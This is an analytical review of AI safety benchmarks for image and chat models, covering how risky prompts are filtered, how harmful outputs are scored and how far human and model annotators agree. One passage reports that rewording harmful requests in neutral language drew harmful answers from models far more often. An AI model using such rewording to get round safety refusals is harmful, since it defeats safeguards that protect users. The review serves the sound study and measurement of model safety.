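Zhang and colleagues conclude that image models with stronger generative ability tend to be riskier, and their risk ratios for T2I-RiskyPrompt fit that claim. SD3 has the highest average, at 0.923, but this may be partly because reviewers kept the prompts that produced risky images with it, and the risk ratio uses the same two seeds as that filtering. The general trend doesn't depend on SD3, because the six models not used in the filtering range from 0.774 for PixArt, one of the older ones, to 0.903 for HiDream.

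The trend depends on the prompts. HiDream produces more harmful images than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on T2I-RiskyPrompt, but fewer on I2P, Unsafe Diffusion, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora, and about the same number on T2ISafety. On I2P it has the lowest score of all eight models. The classifiers and the seed were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the prompts. A model that follows instructions closely will draw a clearly described atrocity, but it may be less likely to add blood or nudity that isn't in the prompt.

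I2P has its own bias. Its prompts were found through pictures that Stable Diffusion had made, which should favour prompts that produce harm on Stable Diffusion, much as the filtering favours prompts that produce harm on SD3 and FLUX. But SafeSora's prompts didn't come from such a search, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the higher score there too. A developer can use T2I-RiskyPrompt to test how a model responds to outright requests for harm, but the results are a poor guide to how often the same model will give ordinary users harmful images they didn't ask for.

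High scores can also make differences between models harder to see. If two models produce harmful pictures on 60% and 80% of attempts, their risk ratios with two pictures per prompt are 84% and 96%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The five newest models in Zhang and colleagues' test all have average risk ratios between 88.1% and 92.3%. Prompts of moderate strength would separate these models better, but the filter may have removed some of those prompts.

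### What the filter discards

Four pictures is a small sample on which to reject a prompt. A prompt that produces harmful pictures 53% of the time on both models will still produce four harmless ones about one time in twenty. So some of the rejected prompts could probably produce the intended harm, even on SD3 and FLUX.

Other discarded prompts might have worked on a different model. The prompts on illegal trade that passed the filter have a risk ratio of 0.916 on SD3 but 0.549 on Janus-Pro, another recent model, so success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. Failure on one model is presumably no stronger as evidence of failure on another. For example, SD3 tends to tone down explicit sexual content. If SD3 toned down a prompt and FLUX rendered it incorrectly, the filter would have removed the prompt even if Janus-Pro would have produced exactly what it described.

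A dataset builder could keep the weak prompts and report how many harmful pictures each model produced from every prompt. A user who needs many harmful pictures could then select the strong prompts, and someone studying a new model could try the prompts that failed on older models.

### Effective prompts and open wording

Prompts that reliably produce harm often name it openly. When Zhang and colleagues put their keyword filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the risk ratio on T2I-RiskyPrompt fell from 0.790 to 0.119. Even though the word list was drawn from the same prompts, a drop this large suggests that the wording usually reveals the harm. The text classifier also stopped most of these prompts, but its reported average risk ratio of 0.170 is too low, since the figures for the 14 subcategories average 0.247.

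This limits what the dataset can test. If an image service checks the words in a prompt first, few of these prompts will reach the image model, and the test will mostly measure the word check.

Effectiveness and open wording are also linked in users' own prompts. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, compared I2P with a list of 800 words that Midjourney reportedly banned. At least one of these words appeared in 34% of the prompts, and more often in prompts with a high rate of inappropriate pictures. Keeping only I2P's most effective prompts would therefore leave a larger share of openly worded ones, even if no prompt were edited.

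But the link is weak. About 1,100 I2P prompts, nearly a quarter of the dataset, contained no word on the list, yet I2P's image classifiers flagged at least half of each prompt's pictures as inappropriate. Brack and colleagues note that some of these pictures are disturbing but not unsafe by stricter definitions, and that roughly a tenth of the prompts concern public figures, whose pictures may be harmful only in a wider context.

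*ART* (2024) argues that plainly worded prompts deserve more attention, because most users mean no harm but can still receive a harmful picture. To build the dataset, the researchers searched Lexica with 81 keywords, discarded any prompt flagged by at least one of three text detectors, and kept those whose pictures at least one of three image detectors classified as unsafe. Like Zhang and colleagues, they selected prompts by their pictures, but they also wanted the wording to look safe. The procedure probably let in some harmless pictures, since a false alarm from one image detector was enough for a prompt to be kept.

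### Perplexity as a measure of clarity

Zhang and colleagues also argue that their prompts are clearer, and they use perplexity as evidence. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σₜ ln P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 86 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 86 equally likely ones. T2I-RiskyPrompt has a perplexity of 86, while the five older datasets range from 1,891 for SafeSora to 3,143 for T2VSafetyBench. T2ISafety's figure is 2,613.

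A perplexity gap that large shows that the texts differ in kind, but not necessarily in clarity. GPT-4o rewrote most of the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, and a fluent sentence from one language model is likely to have low perplexity under another. People who use image models often type lists of fragments, such as "old harbour, fog, oil painting, muted colours". A language model trained on ordinary prose may give that list a high perplexity, although an image model can draw it easily. The sentence "Something happened at the harbour that nobody wanted to talk about" would probably have a lower perplexity, but it doesn't describe what the picture should show.

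The older datasets give little support for treating perplexity as a measure of clarity. If perplexity did measure clarity, and unclear writing were the main reason prompts fail, effectiveness should fall as perplexity rises. I2P and T2ISafety have almost the same perplexity (2,587 and 2,613) but different effectiveness (0.320 and 0.512). T2VSafetyBench has the highest perplexity and the third-highest effectiveness. Five datasets are too few to rule out a connection, and they differ in many other ways.

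The figures are also hard to check, because perplexity depends on the language model used to calculate it, and Zhang and colleagues don't name theirs. If they averaged the perplexity of individual prompts, a few prompts containing strings of symbols could have raised a dataset's figure enormously.

Low perplexity is therefore better evidence that the prompts differ from what users write than that they are clear. A more direct test of clarity would be to have several people describe the picture they expect from each prompt, then check how well their descriptions agree.

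### Weak prompts for chat models

A prompt can also fail to draw a harmful answer from a chat model for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies four common faults in earlier test sets.

- Some prompts repeat one another. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 requests written by a language model, contains 24 that ask for instructions for making a bomb.
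- Some are vague or confused. One AdvBench prompt about eco-terrorism seems to assume that eco-terrorists set out to damage the environment.
- Some are unanswerable. One prompt from another set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any symptoms, and another requests classified information that no model should have seen.
- Some aren't really forbidden. One asks about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answered it readily.

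These faults distort a score in different directions. An unanswerable request makes every model look safer, because even a model that never refuses can't give a useful answer. A permitted request makes a helpful model look dangerous if the evaluator counts any answer as a failure. Repetition gives one topic extra weight. A model that gave harmful answers only to those 24 AdvBench requests would have a 4.6% failure rate from a single weakness.

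Souly and colleagues built a set of 313 prompts to avoid these faults. Each prompt had to be distinct, specific enough for a person to judge the answer, and simple enough for a moderately capable model. They also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This rule makes answers easy to check and ensures that publishing them adds little danger, but it excludes requests for hard-to-find expert knowledge, where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

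They also kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused, whereas validity filtering for images kept prompts that models obeyed. Refusal by several models is good evidence that a request is forbidden, but selecting prompts this way also guarantees that those models will do well on the finished set, at least when they receive the prompts as written.

Effectiveness needs a different measure too, because a chat model can agree to help and then write something useless. Souly and colleagues score each answer as

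score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that isn't a refusal and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for being convincing therefore scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A willing but empty answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

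Five people rated 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. A method that searched for refusal phrases and counted every other answer as harmful gave scores that were, on average, 0.48 higher than the human ratings. StrongREJECT's scores were 0.01 higher. Most of the answers came from prompts designed to get past safety training, so the size of the error may be different for ordinary requests. The StrongREJECT rubric still appears in recent work such as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), but that version instructs the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which would make borderline answers look more harmful.

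Even well-chosen prompts lose value when every current model refuses them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave ten models the original prompts from three sets. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 3.86% of the prompts in AdvBench, 3.54% in StrongREJECT, and 10.55% in HarmBench, another common set. In a set of 313 prompts, 3.54% is about 11 harmful answers, and the 95% interval for a single model with that rate runs from about 1.5% to 5.6%. Such a set can still show that a new version of a model has become much worse, but it can hardly rank models that all do well.

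Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another prompt, with a similarity of at least 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Some of this similarity may come from shared phrasing, since many of the prompts are requests for a tutorial or step-by-step instructions. Even so, the 520 prompts provide much less independent evidence than 520 distinct prompts would.

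Golchin and Wetter mainly criticise AdvBench and HarmBench for relying on alarming words. The most frequent words and phrases in the two sets include "steal", "hack" and "without getting caught", which they say people with bad intentions would seldom use. When they reworded the requests in more neutral language, the same models gave harmful answers far more often. That result depends on whether the reworded requests still ask for the same thing and on the language model that judged the answers. Both work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the view that existing datasets are poor.

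Their claim about how people write is plausible, but their evidence describes the datasets, not users' requests. The I2P prompts are a partial counterexample, because real users wrote them and a third contained a banned word. However, Brack and colleagues point out that the service these people used did not filter prompts, so the users had no reason to choose their words carefully.

A low rate of harmful answers on such sets could mean that a model recognises harm or only that it reacts to certain words. XSTest, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses to study refusals, helps distinguish the two. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording, so a model that reacted only to the words would also refuse many of the safe prompts. The safe prompts don't test whether a model misses harmful requests written in plain language.

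## What human annotators add and how far they agree

Human verification can refer to four different tasks, and people may carry out each one on every item or only on some. Two datasets can therefore both be described as human-verified even if the people involved did entirely different work. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat human verification as something a dataset either has or lacks.

### Four tasks

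An annotator's simplest task is to read an item with its proposed label and decide whether the label fits. This catches obvious mistakes, but the annotator may accept a tolerable label when a better one exists. For example, they might accept "disturbing content" for a prompt about a bar fight that belongs under "violence".

Checking that an output shows the intended harm means looking at the picture, video or answer. This gives direct evidence, but only about that output.

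Written risk reasons are harder to verify. Two people can give different reasons for the same picture and both be right, so counting how often their reasons match makes little sense. A better test would be to give the reasons to a third person and see whether they help that person separate harmful pictures from similar harmless ones.

Human annotators also have to decide unclear cases. In T2ISafety, a third annotator labelled an image when the first two disagreed, which settled the label but did not make the image less ambiguous.

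In *VLSBench*, a test for models that answer questions about pictures, software generated most of the material and people checked it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the text in four older benchmarks revealed the harm. When a safety model judged a picture and question unsafe together, it nearly always judged the question unsafe by itself. They therefore wanted questions that are harmful only in combination with the picture. Language models wrote the questions and toned them down, and an image model made most of the pictures. The researchers and three other labellers then checked that each question was harmless without the picture, was relevant to the picture and did not contradict it.

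GPT-4o assigned the categories, and Hu and colleagues mention no human check of them. The two criteria don't require a pair to be harmful, so a picture of a garden with a question about when to water it would meet both. Hu and colleagues say in their overview that GPT-4o and people removed the safe pairs, but the written criteria include no way to recognise one.

### Every item, a sample or only the conflicts

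Checking every item can correct wrong labels, but only as far as the checkers are accurate. If one person checks 10,000 labels and misjudges 3% of them, about 300 will be wrong afterwards. Estimating that error rate requires a second checker.

Auditing a random sample costs much less than checking every label, and it estimates the error rate for the whole dataset. If people find 30 wrong labels in a random sample of 500, the error rate is about 6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 8%. In a collection of 70,000 prompts, that would mean about 4,200 wrong labels, and the audit would have found only 30 of them. A random sample also provides weak evidence about rare categories. If 1% of the prompts concern self-harm, a sample of 500 will contain about five such prompts.

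Checking only the items on which automatic labels conflict is an efficient way to find errors if the labellers make different errors. Suppose two programs label 10,000 items as harmful or harmless, and each gets 1,000 wrong. If their errors are independent, they conflict on about 1,800 items and are both wrong on about 100. Even if people check the conflicts perfectly, those 100 errors stay in the dataset. If the programs have similar training and get the same 600 items wrong, they conflict on only 800, and 600 errors remain. In the second case, people have fewer items to check and the labels look more reliable, because the programs agree on 92% of the items instead of 82%, but the dataset has six times as many errors.

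Selecting material by automatic labels can also leave most of it unread by people. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 43,851 conversation snippets with Replika, a companion chatbot, from screenshots on Reddit. Three language models screened all of them, and three more judged the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged as unsafe. A person then reviewed the 1,595 conversations that four of the six models had flagged, and 700 more that at least five had flagged.

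Nobody reviewed the 35,185 conversations that the first screening passed, so the dataset can't show how often the models missed harm in them. Ren and colleagues chose the conversations with four flags because these seemed the most uncertain, although a three-three split would be more uncertain. This selection also means that most of the screening models had flagged the dataset's harmless conversations, so a model will probably raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary conversations.

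### Five votes and a discussion

Five annotators relabelled I2P for JailbreakDiffBench, each working alone at first. According to Jin and colleagues, an item received a label if at least three annotators chose it. If no label had three votes, as in a 2-2-1 split, the annotators discussed the item, explaining their reasoning and consulting the written criteria until they reached a consensus.

Five annotators choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" always produce a majority, so the discussions must have mattered mostly for prompts, which had ten possible classes. Some of the splits probably came from overlapping definitions. "Shocking content" includes excessive gore and bodily harm, while "physical harm or violence" includes explicit depictions of gore, so two annotators could agree that a gory prompt was harmful and still vote for different classes.

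Independent votes protect a label against one person's mistakes. Discussion weakens that protection somewhat, because the most confident person may persuade the others, but it can also reveal something only one annotator noticed. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure but don't say how often the annotators needed to discuss a label. In their totals, a prompt with five votes for violence also counts the same as one with three.

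### Labels revised after seeing the models' answers

AICompanionBench had one annotator, who read the 2,123 conversations left after noisy ones were removed and assigned each to one of nine categories. Twenty language models did the same, and Ren and colleagues took the category with the most votes as the models' answer. Cohen's kappa between the annotator's labels and the models' answers was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels, using the models' answers as a reference, and decided the final ones.

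Anyone who labels 2,123 conversations will make mistakes, so it is reasonable for the annotator to recheck labels that differ from those of most of the twenty models. But the annotator may also change correct labels to match the models, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

Suppose a person and a model each label the same 1,000 conversations as safe or unsafe. They agree on 700, and those labels are all correct. They disagree on the other 300, and the person is right on 150 of these and the model on the other 150.

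| | Agreement with the model | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first labels | 70% | 85% |
| The person corrects only real mistakes | 85% | 100% |
| The person adopts the model's answer every time | 100% | 85% |

Agreement is highest when annotators accept every label the model proposes, but the resulting labels are no better than the model's originals. If the model's true accuracy were 85%, it would still score 100% when tested against them.

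This is a concern for AICompanionBench because Ren and colleagues scored the same twenty models against the final labels. GPT-4o scored highest, at 86%. Part of that score may come from labels that the annotator changed to match the models. Ren and colleagues don't report how many labels changed or give a new kappa, so the effect could be large or negligible.

Researchers could measure how much model predictions influence annotators' labels by scoring the models against both the initial and the final labels, and by having a second person settle the changed labels without seeing any predictions. They could also show an annotator some deliberately wrong predictions and count how many the annotator accepts.

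The same risk arises when people confirm a category that a model has proposed, as they did for T2I-RiskyPrompt. When checkers see the proposal from the start, there is no independent judgement to compare with the final label. The procedure for AICompanionBench is better in this respect, because the annotator labelled every conversation before seeing the models' answers.

### How far people agree

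AICompanionBench had only one annotator, so it can't show how far people agree with one another. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a random sample of 400 generated images. Two people independently labelled each image as safe or unsafe, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial labels had a kappa of 0.786, which corresponds to agreement on about 89% of the images (some 43 disagreements) if half were unsafe, or about 93% (some 27 disagreements) if a fifth were.

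Both annotators had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field and had judged unsafe images before. Their kappa is good evidence that two people with similar training can apply nearly the same standard, but it doesn't show that the public shares it.

Two other tasks in the same work show why raw agreement can mislead. The annotators agreed on 89.6% of their decisions about whether an image was too damaged to depict anything, and on 95.6% of those about the apparent gender of the people shown. The kappas were much lower, at 0.719 and 0.776, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 63% of the first set of decisions and 80% of the second.

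Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye and colleagues had five trained raters name any harm they saw in each picture. The table shows how many pictures at least one, two or three raters placed in each category.

| Harm | At least one rater | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit imagery | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic imagery | 386 | 267 | 214 |
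| Stereotypes and bias | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 119 | 14 | 4 |

When one rater saw sexually explicit imagery, a majority usually did too. A majority agreed in just over half of the cases where one rater saw violence, and in 2% of those where one saw a stereotype. Unlike nudity, a stereotype is recognisable only to raters who already know it. Quaye and colleagues suggest that raters' backgrounds and experiences account for much of the disagreement.

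### What a majority label hides

Under majority voting, a picture is labelled "harmful" whether the vote was 5-0 or 3-2. With so few raters, the vote is also a poor measure of wider opinion. A 3-2 vote is compatible with about 15% to 95% of people considering the picture harmful.

Suppose 40% of people would call a picture harmful. A random panel of five has a 32% chance of labelling it harmful by majority vote, and two separate panels would give it different labels 43% of the time. Researchers who treat the label as fixed may count a filter's correct answer as an error.

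Adding raters makes the majority label more stable, but the label still does not record the minority's view. With 104 raters, the same picture would receive the label "safe" about 98% of the time, although two people in five object to it. If the objectors all belong to one group, the majority label systematically leaves out that group's view.

### Ratings from different groups

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as information about whose standards a label reflects. In their view, people's experience can affect why a picture offends them, so merging their ratings into one answer discards valid judgements. Two datasets contain ratings from people recruited from different demographic groups to study this.

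*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In its main part, DICES-350, every rater judged all 350 conversations. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset built from pictures and prompts in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

| | DICES-350 | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 1,000 prompt-picture pairs |
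| Raters after exclusions | 104, all in the United States | 637 |
| Items per rater | 350 | About 50 |
| Ratings per item | 104 | About 32 |
| Target groups | 12, by age and ethnicity | 30, by gender, age and ethnicity |
| Possible answers | Yes, no or unsure, on 16 criteria | Five-point scales for harm to oneself and to others, or unsure |

A second part of DICES has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in India and the United States. Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If 60% of 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the 95% interval for the true share is about 50% to 69%.

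In DICES-350, which group of raters agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than the other groups, but White raters had the highest average share of raters choosing the most popular answer. This may be because reliability measures usually correct for chance agreement, while that share doesn't. A group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities on most conversations, even if its members seldom agree on which ones are unsafe. A claim that one group agrees more than another therefore needs support from more than one measure.

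DIVE has a low overall reliability of 0.24, which isn't typical for pictures because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that had divided earlier raters. Each pair already had six votes, one from the person who submitted it and five from trained raters. The researchers preferred pairs with three "unsafe" votes, then those with two, then four, and took unanimous ones last. The 0.24 also can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.786, which comes from two experienced annotators making a yes-or-no decision on a random sample.

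The group differences in DIVE are real but modest. When raters said how harmful they personally found a picture, Black raters tended to give higher scores than White raters, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest, which is practically no difference. Rastogi and colleagues report even the generational result as statistically significant, but with 31,980 responses, a tiny difference can pass a significance test.

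Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and others

An index above 1 means that members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. The index was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black raters of Generation Z, the youngest group. Of the 31 groups defined by two characteristics, only Black millennials and Black Generation Z raters had results that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Some other groups scored below 1, including Latinx and East Asian raters in the oldest generation, at 0.83.

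Even with a ratio of 1.39 between agreement inside the group and agreement with outsiders, the group's members still disagree a great deal. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall 0.24, their agreement with each other was only about 0.33. Demographic groups therefore explain part of the variation in what people find harmful, but a rater's group is a weak guide to how that person will judge a particular picture. Differences may be larger for some kinds of harm, since Rastogi and colleagues find that group perceptions vary with the type of violation.

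### A stated policy

A benchmark builder could reply that a safety label shouldn't depend on a rater's feelings, because a service has to show or block each picture and an evaluator comparing two models needs the same rule for both. Under a rule that any exposed genitalia count as sexual content, a rater who sees nothing wrong with a nude statue should still apply the label. A split vote then means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear, and raters should settle it by discussing the item against written criteria, as Jin and colleagues' annotators did.

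Training raters in a policy works well for judging whether a model complies with it, but less well for predicting whether people will find the model's pictures harmful. Whoever wrote the policy has already decided which harms to include and how to define them, and training spreads that standard without showing that others share it. Rastogi and colleagues report that ratings in DIVE differ considerably from those of policy-trained raters, although this is less surprising for prompt-image pairs on which the trained raters had disagreed.

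A dataset can use both approaches. Its builder can label each picture under a stated policy and separately record how people from different groups respond to the picture. If many people object to pictures that the policy allows, those who wrote the policy can reconsider it.

### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Before treating a split vote as a difference in standards, researchers have to rule out carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for DICES-350, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If 19 people answered "safe" or "unsafe" at random, they would add nine or ten "unsafe" votes to a conversation that every careful rater considered safe, and those votes could easily look like a minority view.

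Strict exclusion rules can remove raters who have unusual opinions, because they can resemble careless ones. Quaye and colleagues made 10% of each rater's work items with known answers. Average accuracy on these was 92% for pictures and 82% for prompts. One rater scored below 75% on the prompts, but the researchers read the ratings and found that this person mainly differed in choosing "unsure" more often, so they kept the rater. Showing people some items twice is another useful check, since a rater who gives different answers to the same picture a week apart is unlikely to be applying a stable standard.

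Researchers can check separately for unclear items and unclear instructions. In DICES, raters first say whether a conversation is in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. In DIVE, they can choose "unsure" if they don't understand a cultural reference or if the picture is too poor to judge. If raters report these problems mostly on certain items, those items are probably unclear. To test the instructions, researchers can rewrite a definition and give the same items to a new panel. For example, if votes no longer split between "shocking content" and "physical harm" once only one definition mentions gore, the original wording caused the split.

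The question raters are asked can change the result. When DIVE asked how harmful other people would find a picture, the probability for Black compared with White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Raters may disagree on a vague question such as "Is this harmful?" because some are thinking of themselves and others of the public.

Raters can also agree on which items are worse but use different thresholds for flagging them. Suppose one person flags 10% of the items and another flags 40%, including all of the first person's. They agree on 70% of the items, and their kappa is only 0.29, although they might rank every item in the same order. DICES-350 is well suited to detecting this because every rater judged every conversation, so researchers can compare how much each person flagged. In DIVE, each rater saw only about 50 pairs, so a rater's high average may come from strictness or from a harsher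 selection of pictures.

If disagreement remains after these checks, researchers can test whether raters agree more within their own groups than across groups. They can randomly regroup the raters many times and count how often the gap between within-group and cross-group agreement is at least as large as in the real groups. If this is rare, the group difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Raters' explanations can then suggest what the groups disagree about, and DIVE includes 5,372 written comments for this purpose.

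Users of a dataset can choose how to combine raters' votes only if its builder keeps each vote with an anonymous rater number, the rater's group if known, and the instructions in force at the time. They can then apply a majority rule, or a stricter one that flags anything a quarter of some group objects to. If *Adversarial Nibbler* had published only majority labels, its users would know of three pictures with stereotypes but could not find the other 147 in which at least one trained rater had noticed them.

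## Language and vision-language models as annotators

A model annotator can be useful without being perfect. It should be judged by whether it labels about as well as the people it would replace, who also make mistakes, disagree with one another, and need retraining when a policy changes.

There is a strong case for trying a vision-language model as an annotator. Unlike automated text moderation, a current model can read a written policy, look at both the picture and the prompt, and fill in a category, a severity level and a reason at the same time. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the instructions and relabel every item. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, add that people struggle to apply long, intricate guidelines consistently without extensive training and supervision. Automation also spares people from looking at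 thousands of violent and sexual pictures.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the work models can take over. GPT-5 read 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, article by article, and extracted rules in the original languages. Language models then wrote requests and answers that break or respect those rules, and five models labelled each one. The dataset has 51,000 items in 13 language settings. Doing the same by hand would have required lawyers and annotators for every language.

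Two checks tested whether GPT-5 had extracted the rules accurately from the documents. In the first, GPT-5 repeated the extraction five times for five of the languages, and two other models judged that 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning across runs. This is evidence only of consistency, since a model can misread a law in the same way every time. In the second, which is better evidence of accuracy, legal professionals compared samples of the rules with the source texts and rated them 4.4 out of 5 on average.

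### Judging a picture one rule at a time

Simply asking a model whether a picture is safe works badly. When Wang and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, an open vision-language model, whether pictures contained anything unsuitable for public viewing, it caught 62.6% of the unsafe ones. When the prompt included all 14 rules of a written policy, it caught 79.7%. They attribute the errors to vague rules, long rules and biases from training data. Their method, CLUE, deals with these problems in five steps.

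1. A language model scores each rule for objectivity from 0 to 10 and rewrites any rule that scores below 9. For example, a ban on showing people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" became a ban on angles above 90 degrees. Users can change the number.

2. CLIP compares the picture with each rule, and CLUE discards the rules that have little to do with the picture. This removes 67% of the rules and keeps 96.6% of those that the pictures break.

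3. A language model splits each rule into simpler conditions. A rule against injuries that indicate imminent death becomes three conditions: a person or animal is visible, the body has bloody injuries, and the injuries seem to be causing imminent death. A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all of them.

4. The vision-language model answers "yes" or "no" to each condition, and CLUE corrects the answer for bias.

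5. If the result is still unclear, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The correction in step 4 starts from a score for picture *x* and condition *c*:

*s*(*x*, *c*) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A threshold of 0.5 would seem natural, but models lean towards one answer on some questions whatever the picture shows. InternVL2-76B scores below 0.5 on the condition about imminent death for many pictures that do meet it. CLUE therefore asks the same question without a picture, which gives a baseline *s*(∅, *c*), and applies two rules:

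condition not met if *s*(*x*, *c*) − *s*(∅, *c*) < −0.3 × *s*(∅, *c*)

condition met if *s*(*x*, *c*) − *s*(∅, *c*) > 0.8 × (1 − *s*(∅, *c*))

With a baseline of 0.2, CLUE treats the condition as unmet if the picture scores below 0.14 and as met if it scores above 0.84. For scores in between, CLUE cuts the main object out of the picture, if an object detector can find it, and scores the picture again. Suppose a picture of an animal scores highly for a cut throat only because there is blood on the ground. Removing the animal would then hardly change the score. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the evidence was in the animal, and CLUE treats the condition as met.

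The table shows the results on about 700 unsafe and 700 borderline but safe pictures. The last column is calculated from recall and accuracy.

| Model | Recall, general question | Recall, whole policy at once | Recall, CLUE | False-positive rate, CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2% | 36.7% | 88.9% | 16.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 15.5% | 32.3% | 91.2% | 16.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 21.2% |
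| InternVL2-76B | 62.6% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 6.3% |

A model's accuracy as an annotator depends heavily on how it is prompted. With CLUE, InternVL2-8B labels 87.4% of the images correctly, slightly more than the 85.5% that the much larger InternVL2-76B labels correctly when given the whole policy at once. The larger model reaches 94.8% with CLUE.

The reference labels are a weak point in these results. An image model made the pictures from prompts that described either a breach of a rule or a near miss, and the researchers removed pictures that matched their prompts poorly. A picture's label therefore comes mainly from its prompt. The generated pictures also weaken the test of step 1. Accuracy rose from 74% to 98% when the 90-degree rule replaced the vague swimwear rule, but the researchers generated separate pictures for each version, so the second set may have been easier.

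An objective rule can also be too broad. The policy forbids any picture of two people lying on a bed and touching, and any picture of someone taking a bath. CLUE is 98.8% accurate on both rules, but the first would forbid a picture of a father reading to his daughter in bed.

### Audits against people

Several dataset builders have compared automatic labels with human ones. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) presents ViSUv2, a dataset that adds a generated caption and picture to each of 195,000 real captioned photographs. Llama-3.1-8B labelled the generated captions, and the image classifiers NudeNet and Q16 labelled the pictures. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers from ten chat models in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

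| Audit | Labeller | Sample | Human reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, prompts | Three language models, unanimous | Random sample | Three people, cross-checked | About 94% |
| Poppi and colleagues, captions | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | Majority of three | 86% |
| Poppi and colleagues, pictures | NudeNet and Q16 | 1,000 | Majority of three | 81% |
| Zhao and colleagues, all items | At least four of five models | 1,040 | Ten individual annotators | 81.6% |
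| Zhao and colleagues, responses only | At least four of five models | 260 | Ten individual annotators | 72.6% |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, answers | GPT-4o | 3,000 | Bilingual annotators | κ = 0.64 |

Two other results are often compared with these. Shi and colleagues report 93.89% agreement on severity for MME-Safety, and RabakBench, a benchmark for languages used in Singapore, reports kappas between 0.68 and 0.72.

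These numbers measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the labellers. Agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80 if both labellers call half of the items harmful, but only 0.44 if both call a tenth of them harmful. Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. GPT-4o chose from four labels in IndicSafe, while MME-Safety scores severity from 0 to 10, so agreement there depends heavily on whether a 6 counts as matching a 7.

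The choice of sample can also change the result. Poppi and colleagues audited equal numbers of pairs with each combination of safe and unsafe labels, so half of the audited captions were labelled unsafe, compared with 83% in the whole dataset. If the labels were right for 95% of the captions marked unsafe and 77% of those marked safe, the audit would show 86% accuracy, but accuracy across the dataset would be 92%. If the two rates were swapped, the audit would still show 86%, but accuracy across the dataset would be 80%.

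In Zhao and colleagues' audit, individual annotators agreed with the dataset's labels for responses 72.6% of the time, while the majority vote of the same ten people agreed 82.7% of the time. Poppi and colleagues also used majority votes, so the 82.7% figure is the right one to compare with their audit.

The remaining disagreement seems to be concentrated in certain responses, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it. If each annotator had independently agreed with the label 72.6% of the time on every response, the majority would have agreed with it on about 89% of responses, but the actual figure was 82.7%. On the other 45 of the 260 responses, most annotators rejected the label or they split evenly. The models may have been wrong, or annotators without legal training may have misunderstood a rule, such as one about record-keeping.

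Some audits also leave out the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues discarded every item on which fewer than four of the five models agreed, then drew the audit sample from the rest. As with Li and colleagues' unanimity rule, the audit results may therefore overstate the models' reliability on ordinary prompts.

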